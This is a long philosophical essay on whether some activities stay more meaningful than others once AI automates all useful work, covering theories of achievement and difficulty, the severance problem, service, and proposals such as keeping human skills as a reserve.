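Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Golf would then be worth almost nothing, since it matters to nobody whether a ball is in a hole. Hurka rejects this principle and sees an alternative in Marx, who expected people to keep producing things for the sake of producing them after scarcity had ended. On this view, an activity can need a goal without getting its value from that goal. Games are the clearest case, since any value they have must come from the process. This doesn't prove that the process has value, though, and for that Hurka still relies on his two arguments about difficulty.

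Hurka also thinks games are in one way a lesser good. Suppose two activities are equally complex and difficult, but one frees a nation from oppression and the other wins a chess tournament. According to Hurka, freeing the nation is better in itself as well as in its effects, because succeeding at something worthwhile adds value to the effort. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a person spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of that work, even after the person has died, the life was better than if Venice had been destroyed.

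Hurka applies this to Suits's utopia. People there could go through all the procedures of medicine, but if pushing a button cured the patient, they would miss the value of actually curing someone. So his theory partly supports the equal-meaning claim, because surgery would lose some of its value and move closer to chess. But tic-tac-toe would still rank below both.

### Bradford on effort and competence

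The philosopher Gwen Bradford developed a fuller theory in her book *Achievement* (2015). Her summary in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, which need not be valuable. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but a person who climbs there achieves a great deal, while a person who goes by helicopter achieves hardly anything.

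For Bradford, difficulty is a matter of effort, so it depends on who is doing the activity. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford also requires competence, which excludes people who have no idea what they are doing, such as someone who stumbles on a cure for cancer by accident. An achievement can still involve plenty of luck, as the discovery of penicillin did. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, explains that Bradford understands competence in terms of justified true beliefs about what one is doing. Someone who wins at chess by secretly relaying a computer's moves might meet this requirement, since they know exactly how they are winning, but they have achieved nothing because relaying moves takes no effort.

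Bradford explains why effort is good, even though people usually try to avoid it, by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that it is good to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. She counts the will and reason among these capacities. Difficult tasks exercise the will, and performing a task competently exercises reason. An achievement combines the two in a single process, which she thinks makes it worth more than both would be separately.

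Bradford's main evidence is a thought experiment, retold in Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018). Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the ordinary frustrations of a writer, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater, and that only the difficulty can explain why. Many readers will agree that Jones deserves more admiration. It is less clear that writing his novel was a better thing to do than writing Smith's, since they may admire him only for his remarkable endurance.

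This theory applies more directly to particular performances than to activities. As Hirji points out, a schoolchild's solution to a simple equation could be as great an achievement as a mathematician's new proof if both took the same effort. By the same reasoning, a small child who works out how never to lose at tic-tac-toe may achieve more than a grandmaster who beats a beginner without trying. Chess outranks tic-tac-toe for most adults only because it takes more effort. The theory still contradicts the equal-meaning claim, since some ways of spending an afternoon would have more value than others.

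Hirji doubts that effort is the right measure of achievement. In an example from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and writes masterpieces, while Judith, kept to housework and married early, produces mediocre sonnets with great effort. Bradford's theory implies that Judith's achievement may be greater than William's, and even that it is greater than if she had written better poems in a fairer society. Hirji finds this hard to accept because it leaves out Judith's tragedy, that she never became the poet she could have been. Hirji also describes a violinist who, after months of practice, plays a very difficult piece with ease, and the ease seems to be part of the achievement. Hirji proposes instead that an achievement tests the limits of some valuable human capacity, such as the will, musical ability or creative ability.

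### Rawls's grass counter

Rawls's man who enjoys only counting blades of grass is a problem for any theory that values difficulty. Counting a whole lawn without losing one's place would take enormous patience. If difficulty is good in itself, it is not obvious why counting grass should be worse than chess.

Bradford considers a similar case, washing all one's clothes by hand with a washboard. She accepts that it would be an achievement and notes that people do choose such things, as when they bake bread or brew beer although they could buy better. She thinks people should not take up the washboard because they have more pressing things to do and more valuable achievements to pursue. But AI-driven abundance would remove most of the pressing things, so she would have to rely on the claim that other achievements are more valuable. If effort is what makes them more valuable, a gruelling day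 of counting grass could be worth more than a pleasant day of chess. She could reply that counting makes little use of reason, which is the other half of her theory.

Hurka's model looks worse at first. Suppose the man counts a thousand blades of grass, each a small goal on the way to the total. Each blade is worth 1 unit and the total is worth 1,001, so the afternoon scores 2,001 units, far more than the 17 for the plan with seven goals. Hurka can avoid this mistake because he allows that achievements made up only of goals of the same repetitive type may have no significant value. But then chess ranks above counting mainly because it is more varied, and neither effort nor the number of steps could produce that ranking alone. Hurka can say that varied tasks are harder because they take more skills, but a very long monotonous task is hard as well. He seems to value the sort of difficulty that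 exercises judgement.

### Practices and the hidden-output test

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), gives a different reason for thinking that chess is better than counting grass. He calls chess a practice, meaning a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own rewards, which over time expands people's powers and their ideas of what is worth aiming at. His other examples include football, farming and architecture. He does not count tic-tac-toe, planting turnips or laying bricks as practices, although the last two can be parts of one.

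MacIntyre distinguishes rewards that people can get only through a practice from rewards such as money and fame, which they can get in many ways. He imagines teaching chess to a child who does not want to learn, and paying the child sweets to play and more sweets to win. As long as the child wants only sweets, cheating makes sense. Once the child comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess involves, cheating defeats the purpose. If machines gave everybody unlimited sweets, people would still have to play chess to get those other rewards. So MacIntyre's account fits an abundant world quite well. It also explains what the grass counter lacks, since nobody shares his activity or has standards for him to learn from and improve. However, the account separates practices from other activities without ranking the practices, so it cannot settle whether chess is better than architecture.

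An essay published in 2026 uses MacIntyre's idea of a practice to decide which tasks people should keep from AI. Its author argues that some standards in a practice have one right answer, while others can be met in many ways. A citation either follows the required format or does not, but there are countless ways to make an argument persuasive or a melody beautiful. Choosing among them takes practical reasoning, which the author thinks a practice rewards. On this view, a spell checker is harmless, but a program that writes the argument takes the person's place.

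The author proposes a hidden-output test to tell the two apart. A curtain hides a piece of work the moment it is finished, and an interviewer who can see behind it asks the supposed maker how they tried to meet each of the open standards and how their choices show up in the result. A student who pasted the assignment into a chatbot will have nothing to say. Someone who edits a machine's draft may have plenty to say, but the author does not think this is enough, because the editor is responding to choices the machine made first.

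The author offers the test only as a rough check, since nobody remembers every decision. It may be unfair to jazz musicians, who often cannot explain what they did. It also checks only whether a person really took part, so someone who spent a year building a bad matchstick cathedral could pass it easily.

The distinction does explain why counting grass seems empty, since a lawn has a certain number of blades and the counter has nothing to decide. But standards with one right answer can be very demanding. One of the author's examples is whether a tumour meets the criteria for malignancy, which implies that doctors lose nothing important when AI takes over that judgement. On Hurka and Bradford's view, doctors would lose a good deal, because learning to make that judgement well takes years. Much of mathematics has right answers too. Anyone who sides with the essay here has to say that these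 activities are worthwhile because of the choices they involve, not their difficulty.

### Games as an art of action

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes two ways of playing. Some people play because they want to win. Others take on the wish to win for a while because they want the struggle. Nguyen's clearest evidence is games like Twister, where the fun is in falling over, but falling on purpose spoils it. Players have to try to win even though winning is not why they are playing. Nguyen argues that much of what a good game offers is an aesthetic experience of one's own action, such as the elegance of a solution that fits the problem exactly.

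In a review, Hurka (2022) agrees that games offer such experiences and that the experiences have worth, but doubts that they account for as much of the value of games as Nguyen thinks. He is puzzled by Nguyen's complaint that difficulty is a "commonplace". Nguyen may mean that difficulty is too common to explain why people bother to invent games. If so, the complaint would lose its force under abundance, when there might be little difficulty left except what people arranged for themselves.

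Nguyen's account would rank some games differently from Hurka's. Twister might rank higher, and a long, ugly, exhausting game might rank lower. Tic-tac-toe would still come near the bottom for adults, since it leaves little room for an elegant move.

### If skill could be installed

All of this assumes that skill takes work. In a deeply redundant world, a machine might write the ability to play the violin into the brain. Karlan imagines a being who comes into existence with a virtuoso's abilities three seconds before a concert and plays a Paganini concerto flawlessly. This seems to Karlan to be a real achievement, even though the violinist has never struggled. Bradford would have to say that it is not an achievement for the violinist, because playing it took no effort. It might be one on Hirji's account if the concerto tested the limits of the violinist's ability.

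The ranking depends heavily on whether achievement requires effort or only skill. If effort is essential, installing skills would make one activity after another worthless as an achievement. Wongsamut (2025), in *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, discusses the same worry about editing people's genes and defends Bradford's view that difficulty is a source of value. If skill is enough, playing the violin keeps its value, but then it is hard to see why anybody should practise.

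Karlan partly answers the worry about effort. Most human skills are far from their limits, so when training gets easier, the best people move on to harder things. An implant that made today's concertos easy might lead to concertos that nobody can play now. This answer holds until people reach the limits of what a body or brain can do, and full automation might bring them quite close to those limits.

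Someone could also decline the implant and learn the violin slowly. That would be a game in Suits's sense, and its difficulty would be optional, like that of climbing a mountain that has a cable car. A theory like Hurka's gives no reason to think the difficulty is worth less because it is optional, since on his view choosing something because it is difficult adds to its value. Still, optional difficulty does seem more artificial when the alternative is so easy, and some people might find it impossible to take seriously.

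Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has described the opposite attitude leading to a world where machines do all the work and people play computer games. Because the games take effort, people use other programs to help them win, until everybody stares forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky thinks that valuable activities need a real challenge that people meet with their own skill. But if a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers one for thirty dollars, he thinks the researcher should buy it, because patients matter more than the pleasure of the search. Some goals are valuable only once somebody has reached them, so people who want a lasting purpose need goals whose pursuit is itself worthwhile.

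### Difficult for people or for machines

A theorem that is hard for people to prove may be trivial for a machine. If difficulty makes an activity valuable, it matters who finds it difficult. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, said when he retired that he could no longer be at the top no matter what he did.

The theories mostly define difficulty in terms of human effort or ability. Bradford measures it by the effort of the person doing the activity, so machines make no difference. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, finds that account incomplete. Hirji reports his suggestion that a task can also be difficult if an adult of average ability would probably fail at it. Machines do not directly affect this measure either, but if the average adult had an implant that improved their abilities, many tasks that are now difficult by this measure would become easy.

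*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) treats the value of difficulty as competitive. AI poses a greater threat to this kind of theory, because people would lose a competition that included machines. But it would be odd to include them. Karlan points out that nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster. He also doubts that being the best matters much in itself. If the only five Go players in the universe were all bad, the best of them would have little to be proud of, because most of the value is in how well people play.

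Karlan also argues that AlphaGo achieved nothing, because Go was not difficult for it and it did not act on reasons as a person does. That argument may not hold for future machines, but the comparison with the jet does not depend on it. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) warns against a related mistake. For a long time computers could not do many of the things most worth doing, and people came to assume that whatever a computer could do was menial. Now that computers can write essays and paint, that assumption would imply that nearly everything is menial. The better conclusion is that a machine's ability to do something does not make it pointless for a person to do it.

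### The achievement gap and its critics

Many people have their best chance of achieving something in paid work, and Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that AI is opening gaps in achievement at work. On their account, an achievement at work is more valuable when the output is valuable, when the worker did a lot to cause it, when it required effort or sacrifice, and when the worker chose to do it. Automation can reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs, because they may end up supervising machines, maintaining them or following their instructions.

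Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that some achievement gaps will appear but does not think they imply less achievement overall. If AI takes over diagnosis, specialists lose a skill that was hard to acquire. But a rural doctor with the same software can now save patients who would have died, and Scripter calls this achievement spread. Automation can also free people for other difficult work, which he calls an achievement swap. An economist told him that statistics software had taken over the tedious calculations of thirty or forty years ago and left more time for designing models, which is just as hard and more enjoyable.

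Scripter describes a case in which this optimism would fail. If a company sold a device that let anyone cure any illness with a touch, more people would recover, but healing would no longer be an achievement because it would no longer be difficult. He replies that AI will not change medicine in this way in the near or middle term, and that other parts of the job will stay hard. That may well be true, but full automation goes further than the device, since nobody would need a human even to do the touching, and there would be no harder useful task to switch to. Scripter's argument applies to the years in which machines do some of the work. Under full automation, people would have to look for achievement outside useful work.

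Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their main examples, the Amazon warehouse worker whose scanner dictates every step. The work is still physically hard, so on Bradford's theory it still offers achievements, and choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement. Scripter argues that the workers instead lose control over their own movements, under constant surveillance and the fear of dismissal. He calls this an autonomy gap and worries that managers who mistake it for a lack of achievement will respond with prizes and competitions. This seems right about warehouses, but in an abundant world nobody would have to take such a job to pay the rent, so this loss is mostly a problem of the transition to abundance.

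In a more radical criticism, a philosopher writing in the *Journal of Ethics* in 2023 denies that achievements are what make work meaningful. Achievements end. A person can finish a book on Kant but never finishes philosophy, and the book was worth finishing because writing it was a way of doing philosophy. The critic concludes that the most meaningful work consists of practices, in a sense close to MacIntyre's, which have no end point and whose standards develop as people pursue them. The standards have to develop because someone who masters a fixed set of rules and techniques, as in Sudoku, can only go on solving puzzles by rote.

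The critic adds that practices are safe from automation because a machine can take over only a procedure whose steps somebody has already defined. AI's recent results in mathematics cast doubt on this, and full automation would in any case include open-ended work.

Without that protection, the practice view also has trouble with usefulness. The critic counts both engagement and good effects as parts of meaning, and doubts that a fully specified task could still be meaningful for a person once a machine can do it. It is not clear why an open-ended task should be different. For nursing, the critic answers that care robots do not really care, so if they replaced nurses, nobody would be doing the caring. But a theorem does not need anyone to care about it, so mathematicians would have to fall back on the value of working something out for themselves.

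## The case that meaning depends on being needed

A surgeon whom no patient needs could still enjoy doing something difficult well. But many surgeons would say they took up surgery because they wanted sick people to recover, and wanted the recovery to depend partly on them, rather than for the difficulty. If that dependence is what made surgery more meaningful than chess, automation narrows the gap by making surgery less meaningful, without making chess any more so.

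A writer in the New Statesman (2019) argued that a society without work would undermine the relationships, with other people and with the environment, that make lives meaningful. People who share this worry can agree that there would be plenty to do, but they doubt that self-chosen projects can replace work that somebody else needs.

### The severance problem

John Danaher named this worry the severance problem in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that a flourishing and meaningful life requires a significant connection between what people do and what happens to them and the world around them, and that widespread automation severs this connection. He concludes that widespread automation undermines people's capacity to live such lives. Tigard quotes the argument in full in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021).

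In an automated world, a biologist working on a cure for malaria can still do experiments, and patients still recover, but they recover because a machine has already found the cure.

Automation severs the connection only where a machine would have produced the same result anyway. A chess player's moves still decide who wins, and a man who insults his brother still angers him. So the second premise is true of curing diseases and growing food but false of many other activities. To show that nobody could live meaningfully, the argument must assume that only the connections automation severs count as "significant" in the first premise. Danaher himself draws a milder conclusion, that people would still find some meaning in what they do, but less.

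Tigard thinks that severance already affects ordinary life, since phones now find people's way around and remember birthdays for them. He also worries about machines whose decisions nobody can explain, such as a program that refuses someone a loan, and he proposes designing some machines to recognise and answer people's demands for reasons. That might help the loan applicant feel less cut off, but it would do little for the biologist, who may fully understand how the machine found the cure.

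### Danaher's case against work

Danaher nevertheless wants paid work to end. In *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he defines work as doing something for an economic reward or in the hope of one. He accepts that some people have good jobs, but argues that labour markets in most rich countries have settled into a pattern that is very bad for many workers and getting worse.

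He gives three reasons. Employers have powers over their staff that people would not tolerate in a government, such as searching their bags at random, and one insurance company paid its workers a bonus for proving that they slept eight hours a night. Firms also hand work to contractors, who get short contracts and carry more of the risk. Finally, people think about work when they are not working, so students choose even their hobbies with employers in mind. No worker or employer can fix this alone, because each is acting sensibly given what everybody else does.

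These complaints are all about employment. A lifeboat volunteer has no employer tracking her sleep, but people still need her. So Danaher could be right about jobs even if being needed is one of the best things in life.

Danaher (2019) sees part of this difficulty himself. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* points out that any automation powerful enough to end bad jobs would also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people would have liked to do with their free time. He once suggested that people could keep up by merging with machines. He now thinks this is a gamble on technology that may not arrive, and that if it worked it might pull people back into the jobs they had escaped.

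Danaher recommends withdrawing into a life of games, family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition of a game the condition that it must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no higher purpose. The skills and friendships that people develop in games are still real. He especially admires craftspeople, such as master furniture-makers and chess players, and thinks they would do better if they didn't need to earn money, which often forces them to produce mediocre things quickly.

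Critics say a life of games is poorer than one spent curing diseases. Danaher answers that people can flourish in many ways and that these are hard to rank. His answer resembles the sceptical version of the equal-meaning claim, but it applies to whole lives, and his praise of craft suggests he does rank activities within a life of games.

He also answers that people might have a duty to withdraw even if a life of games were worse. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving because it would put others at risk. By the same reasoning, automation could make some useful work worse than playing games, such as the work of a surgeon who operated less safely than a machine in order to feel useful.

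Danaher argues in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* that people are unlikely to become obsolete in everything. Scientists and armies once employed people to do arithmetic, and digital computers made those people obsolete although they were as good at it as ever. Chess players did not become obsolete when machines overtook them, since people do not value chess mainly for its usefulness. Danaher's conclusion seems right, but it comforts only those who already value their activity as chess players value chess. Someone who did arithmetic because engineers relied on the answers lost what they cared about.

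### Lederman on discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who dreads a world in which machines do all mathematics, feels the pull of the pessimistic view but ends up rejecting it. He begins with discovery, which he learned as a child to admire above almost everything. Discoveries are scarce, because once somebody has seen a territory nobody else can be the first to see it. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated when he reached the South Pole in 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had beaten him by a month. If machines discover everything first, nobody can live a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in itself, that loss may be irreparable.

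Lederman answers by imagining that we learn an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because his discovery relieved a great deal of human suffering that the alien's had not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the lives saved, the understanding gained and the discoverer's joy.

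The case shows that being first matters little. But Fleming knew nothing about the alien and made the discovery independently, so the case doesn't test whether finding something out for oneself matters. To test that, we would have to imagine Fleming copying the alien's notes. He would have saved just as many people, but most of us would admire him less as a scientist.

The case is also less reassuring about automation than it seems. Fleming's work mattered because the alien had not shared the drug. Drugs discovered by machines would be available to people, so a person who rediscovered one that every pharmacy already stocked would save nobody. If discovery matters mainly for its consequences, automation removes most of its value, although the joy and the understanding remain.

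### Service, Marx and Alquist

Lederman thinks the loss of service is a better reason for dread. By service he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He considers service, unlike discovery, good in itself. Meeting her patients' needs makes a nurse's own life better, in addition to the good it does them.

He finds the same thought in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" in its modern sense. Domin, who manages the robot factory, promises that within ten years robots will produce enough to end poverty and drudgery. His engineer Alquist replies that there was "something good in service and something great in humility". The robots later kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

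Karl Marx developed a philosophical version of this idea in his notebooks of 1844. In Lederman's summary, people who produce things for others come to recognise the other person in themselves, and so fully realise their human nature. Marx, in his notes on the economist James Mill, imagined two people who make things for each other. Each enjoys making the product and knowing that it has met the other's need. If this is essential to human nature, nobody could fully realise their nature in a world where no one's work was needed.

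It matters whether service requires that nobody else could have met the need. If it does not, a human baker might still serve people in a world of baking machines, just as a lifeguard who reaches a drowning child first saves her even if a colleague is close behind.

But today's customers have ordinary reasons to choose one baker over another, such as a shorter walk. Under full automation, the machine's bread is at least as good, cheap and convenient as the human's. Customers who still buy from the human do so because they like the baker, like the idea of a human baker, or feel sorry for one, in which case the customer is serving the baker. Lederman doesn't discuss this. He assumes that machines already meet all important needs, which seems fair for most work.

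### A loss worth grieving

Lederman says everyone should agree that the end of needed work would be a loss. But he disagrees with the "hardline pessimists", who think nothing could make up for it. His several arguments against them vary in strength.

One objection is that pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post praising "lying flat", describing how he had given up work to cycle to Tibet and read philosophy. The post resonated with overworked young people across China. This is good evidence that people hate many jobs. But pessimists can easily reply that factory work is bad because of the hours and the bosses, and good in so far as somebody needs the product.

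He also accuses the pessimists, and his own earlier self, of "misplaced machismo". He thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's diseases because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. That criticism is fair to anyone who wishes the diseases would continue, but less fair to a retired doctor who is delighted that nobody gets polio any more and still misses being useful. Lederman comes close to describing this doctor when he discusses grief.

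Lederman compares his feelings with the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. The old people grieve, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. Lederman thinks people could reasonably grieve for needed work in the same way, even in a world that was better overall.

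The love of family and friends, art beyond anything people can make now, and projects of the kind Suits called games would make that world better. Lederman adds the work of becoming a particular person with a style and character of one's own, which he thinks no machine can take over. He also thinks that some understanding is good in itself, whoever found it first. Understanding how penicillin works may matter mainly because penicillin cures people, but understanding mathematics or the nature of our existence could be worth having even if it had no practical use.

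All of this implies that some activities matter more than others. On Lederman's view, love matters more than work ever did, and studying mathematics may be worth more than studying pharmacology once nobody needs human pharmacologists. So the end of needed work would make activities equal in only one respect.

Lederman admits that none of this consoles him. Today he feels part of humanity's joint projects, even though his own work is in what he calls a backwater, because he can roughly follow what the leading researchers are doing. He expects that he could not follow what superintelligent machines were doing, and so would no longer feel part of those projects. This loss is different from no longer being needed. An amateur who reads about physics may feel that physics is partly theirs, even though physicists don't need them.

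### Whether people can swap one source of meaning for another

Scripter doubts the common response that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, and Lederman's list of compensations is a version of that response. Scripter quotes the economist Daniel Susskind, who suggests that work matters to people largely because it takes up so much of their lives, and that people without jobs might find meaning in whatever filled their time instead.

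Scripter accepts that nothing permanently ties meaning to paid work, but he argues that this makes the loss worse for people alive now, because their society and their own lives have formed around work. He says that jobs give people the organisations and equipment they need to contribute much, so a nurse who loses her hospital job can no longer do most of what she could for patients. Having a job is also a sign of respectability, and people who lose one may come to see themselves as failures. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who trace "deaths of despair" in the American working class more to the collapse of a way of life that depended on jobs than to lost wages. He concedes to Bostrom that these harms may not arise where nobody has worked for a long time.

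Scripter also argues that a person who loses one source of meaning may be unable to take up another. On the theories he favours, meaning comes from projects, commitments and identities built up over years. Somebody who has driven lorries for thirty years and thinks of himself as a trucker cannot exchange that for the cello, however rewarding cellists find it. A displaced designer may lack both the training and the interest that music would require. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He expects AI to make it worse by removing sources of meaning suddenly (a "meaning whack") and by removing whole kinds of them at once (a "meaning wipe"), so that the trucker cannot move to another firm.

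If this is right, the equal-meaning claim is false, because people's pasts make some activities more meaningful to them than others. Driving and chess would not be equally meaningful to the trucker, even if neither were useful to anyone. But the argument does not show that meaning depends on being needed. Someone who had played an online game for thirty years would suffer a similar loss if the company shut it down, even though nobody had ever needed them to play.

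Being needed still matters to meaning because of what people are committed to. Scripter's theories seem to imply that a redundant surgeon could keep some meaning by operating on simulated patients, since the surgeon would still have the skill and identity. Most surgeons would probably find this hollow, because they committed themselves to helping patients and the simulation has no real ones.

Scripter limits his argument to the transition. Children who grow up in an abundant world would form their identities around whatever it offers, and Lederman also expects them to manage better than he would.

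### When a whole society loses its standard

Scripter builds on the work of Santiago Mejia, who thinks the loss would be shared as well as personal. Mejia relies on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006), about the Crow people of the northern American plains. The Crow organised their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring peoples, and ranked men by their deeds in battle. Then the buffalo disappeared, the Crow moved to a reservation and the United States government ended the fighting. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said of the time that followed, "After this nothing happened."

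According to Mejia, paid work similarly organises life in Western countries. School prepares people for it, retirement follows it, and the working week defines the weekend. He rejects the idea that work matters because it takes up so much time, since sleep does too and nobody writes about meaningful sleep. If work disappeared, he argues, people might face a crisis, unable to make sense of what a meaningful life would be.

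This account of the Crow comes closer than any other in the debate to describing how the sceptical version of the equal-meaning claim could come true. The Crow lost the conditions under which one deed could be braver than another in the sense they understood, without ever deciding that all deeds were equally brave.

Scripter objects that Mejia never explains how a crisis in a culture makes an individual's life less meaningful. An economist who loses her job to a machine may understand what has happened, but that does not restore what she has lost. The comparison with the Crow is also imperfect, because they lost land, food and freedom along with the hunt, whereas people in an abundant world would gain comfort and free time. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the Crow's despair came from losing their standard of a good life. Lear's book is also largely about how Plenty Coups helped his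 people towards a new idea of courage suited to their new circumstances, so a society that loses its way of ranking activities may eventually find another.

### Meaning without wage work

Knell and Rüther, whom Scripter credits with the idea of a "striving gap", think that a life without wage work could be meaningful enough. They start, however, from the claim that an intention gives meaning only if it has a realistic chance of success. A surgeon's sincere intention to save patients would therefore not make her life meaningful if machines did all the saving. Sisyphus could reasonably try to leave his stone at the top for the first few days, but not after a thousand years. Once machines leave nothing for people to contribute, trying to contribute becomes irrational in the same way, and people lose the striving as well as the achievement.

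Knell and Rüther are not convinced by Danaher's games either. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's stone roll back a million times and then stay at the top. He would have a goal and an artificial obstacle, as a game requires, but they doubt that his labour would be any more meaningful. The example is less damaging than it looks, because Hurka already allows that very repetitive achievements may have no significant value. He could agree about the stone and still defend chess.

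Knell and Rüther propose expanding the caring and teaching professions and sharing the jobs out so that everybody could do a few hours of such work. In the rest of their time, people could study science and art that others had made. Knell and Rüther point out that following a difficult theory or a symphony takes considerable effort, in reply to the many philosophers who think that only active contribution gives life meaning. They also think their proposal is more practical than asking everyone to become a researcher or an artist, because then nobody would have time to read or look at what all the others produced.

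The first part assumes that machines without feelings cannot adequately replace people in care and teaching. If full automation extends to these jobs, that part fails. Studying would still be meaningful, because understanding a proof is worth as much to a student no matter who found it. Knell and Rüther think that most people would judge studying more meaningful than trivial games. They accept that people with little talent for care and little interest in art or science would have less meaning in their lives. On their view, activities would differ in meaning even when nobody needed anyone.

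### Bostrom's proposals

Bostrom asks what could give people purpose under deep redundancy, when even study and child-rearing would go better without human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* arranges his suggestions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating.

People could pursue meaning in several ways that don't involve being needed. Those with the least strict standards for meaning could have machines safely stimulate their brains to produce joy and even an intense feeling of meaning. People who think that feelings are not enough could appreciate art and science, with improved minds if they liked. People who want a chance of failure could play games or climb Everest, ignoring the machine that could carry them up, as climbers now ignore the helicopter.

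For people who insist on making a difference to somebody else, Bostrom suggests a pledge. One person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and could have a machine make them sad if the promise is hard to keep. The climber can then save somebody from sadness, and the person who made the promise helps by giving the climber a purpose. The reviewer finds this "a little gimmicky" and suggests a more natural version, playing in a sporting competition that one's community cares about.

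The football version is better because the supporters' hopes do not exist to keep the players busy. In the pledge, the other person will be sad because the climber wanted somebody to need them. A climber who cared about the other person's happiness would ask them to drop the promise.

Religious duties and duties to the dead avoid this problem. A machine cannot fast on Yom Kippur for somebody else, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Her wish was not invented to keep them busy. These duties would make remembering her more meaningful than counting grass, but they would take up little of people's time. The reviewer also wonders whether going to church would feel like a routine obligation, such as paying taxes, if superintelligent people could work out which religion, if any, was true.

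Bostrom seems to have no proposal for people who want to make a unique contribution to the lives of many living people. The reviewer answers that most people don't make such a contribution now.

The reviewer is most enthusiastic about an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where the helpful machines do not operate. Somebody who fell into a crevasse there would really die, so two climbers on one rope would need each other without any pledge. They would have created that need by going there, but so do climbers today, and few people think it trivial when a climber holds a falling partner.

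### Keeping skills as a reserve

In August 2026, a writer proposed a way for people to be needed without switching the machines off. If machines did all the surgery and mathematics, then after a generation or two no human could teach either subject. People would also depend entirely on the machines, so anything that disabled the machines would be a catastrophe. The writer suggests that people each pick a speciality, perhaps learn it from the machines, and take pride in being as good as possible at it without their help. They would never match the machines but could step in if the machines failed. The writer grants that these activities would still be games in Suits's sense, but games with a function that society could value.

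The proposal has some precedent. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because of worries that an attacker could disable satellite navigation.

Even if machines could do every other task at least as well as people, people would have an advantage as a reserve against machine failure, because they fail for different reasons than machines do. A second set of machines kept in storage could also serve as a reserve, but a fault or an attack that disabled the first set might disable the second as well. People's advantage would shrink if engineers could build backup machines that shared no weaknesses with the originals.

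Whether a very unlikely need is enough to make an activity meaningful depends on how unlikely it is and how much is at stake. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the machines failing during a reserve surgeon's career, and that the surgeon would then save 500 lives. On average, each reserve surgeon saves half a life, which is more than many people can expect to save through their jobs today. If the chance is one in a million, it takes 2,000 surgeons to save one life on average. The average also falls as more people become reserve surgeons, so a country may need its first thousand much more than its fifty-thousandth.

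Nearly all reserve surgeons would retire without ever treating anybody who needed them. Their training could still be worthwhile, just as a fire extinguisher is worth having in a house that never burns down. But people want to feel needed, and that may be hard when the emergency they trained for has never happened. Volunteer lifeboat crews are called out often enough to expect another call, but after two centuries of reliable machines, a reserve surgeon might well see the role as ceremonial.

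The proposal does rank activities, but the ranking would disappoint most mathematicians. After a collapse, people would first need food, clean water, medicine and electricity, so hobbies such as growing vegetables, sailing and repairing radios would rank above number theory. Some mathematics would rank higher, especially the mathematics needed to understand or rebuild the machines. Pure mathematics would rank near chess unless it had some other claim to meaning, such as the value of understanding it.

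### Work that only keeps people busy

Governments might also try to keep people needed by keeping them employed. Keynes wanted to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, and that work would at least be real, since somebody would want the product. When no such work remains, a government could pay people to dig holes and fill them in. Nobody would need the holes, so the work would meet only the diggers' own need to feel needed, and diggers who understood this would no longer feel needed.

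Danaher discusses the anthropologist David Graeber's argument that many office jobs already serve no purpose and that the people in them know it. Danaher points out that even a job with pointless tasks is not a game, because the worker needs the income. In an abundant world the worker would no longer need the income, and only the pointless tasks would remain.

One way to test whether work is needed is to ask who would lose something if the worker stopped. Supporters lose something when a football team walks off the pitch, but if the hole-digger stops, nobody loses anything except perhaps the digger. The reserve surgeons pass the test as long as people would want a reserve even if everybody already had plenty to do. If engineers built a reliable backup and officials kept the scheme going because they worried about what the surgeons would do otherwise, the surgeons' work would be no more needed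 than the hole-digger's.

A ban on machines is a harder case. Suppose a government outlawed surgical robots so that surgeons would have a purpose again. Patients would then need human surgeons, and a surgeon who saved a child's life under the ban would really have saved it. But other children whom the robots could have saved would die, and the surgeons would be like a lifeguard who hides the life jackets to have people to rescue. Lederman's charge of narcissism fairly applies to anyone who supports the ban for that reason. A surgeon who cared more about patients recovering than about curing them himself would oppose it.

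## The case that human relationships would decide what is meaningful

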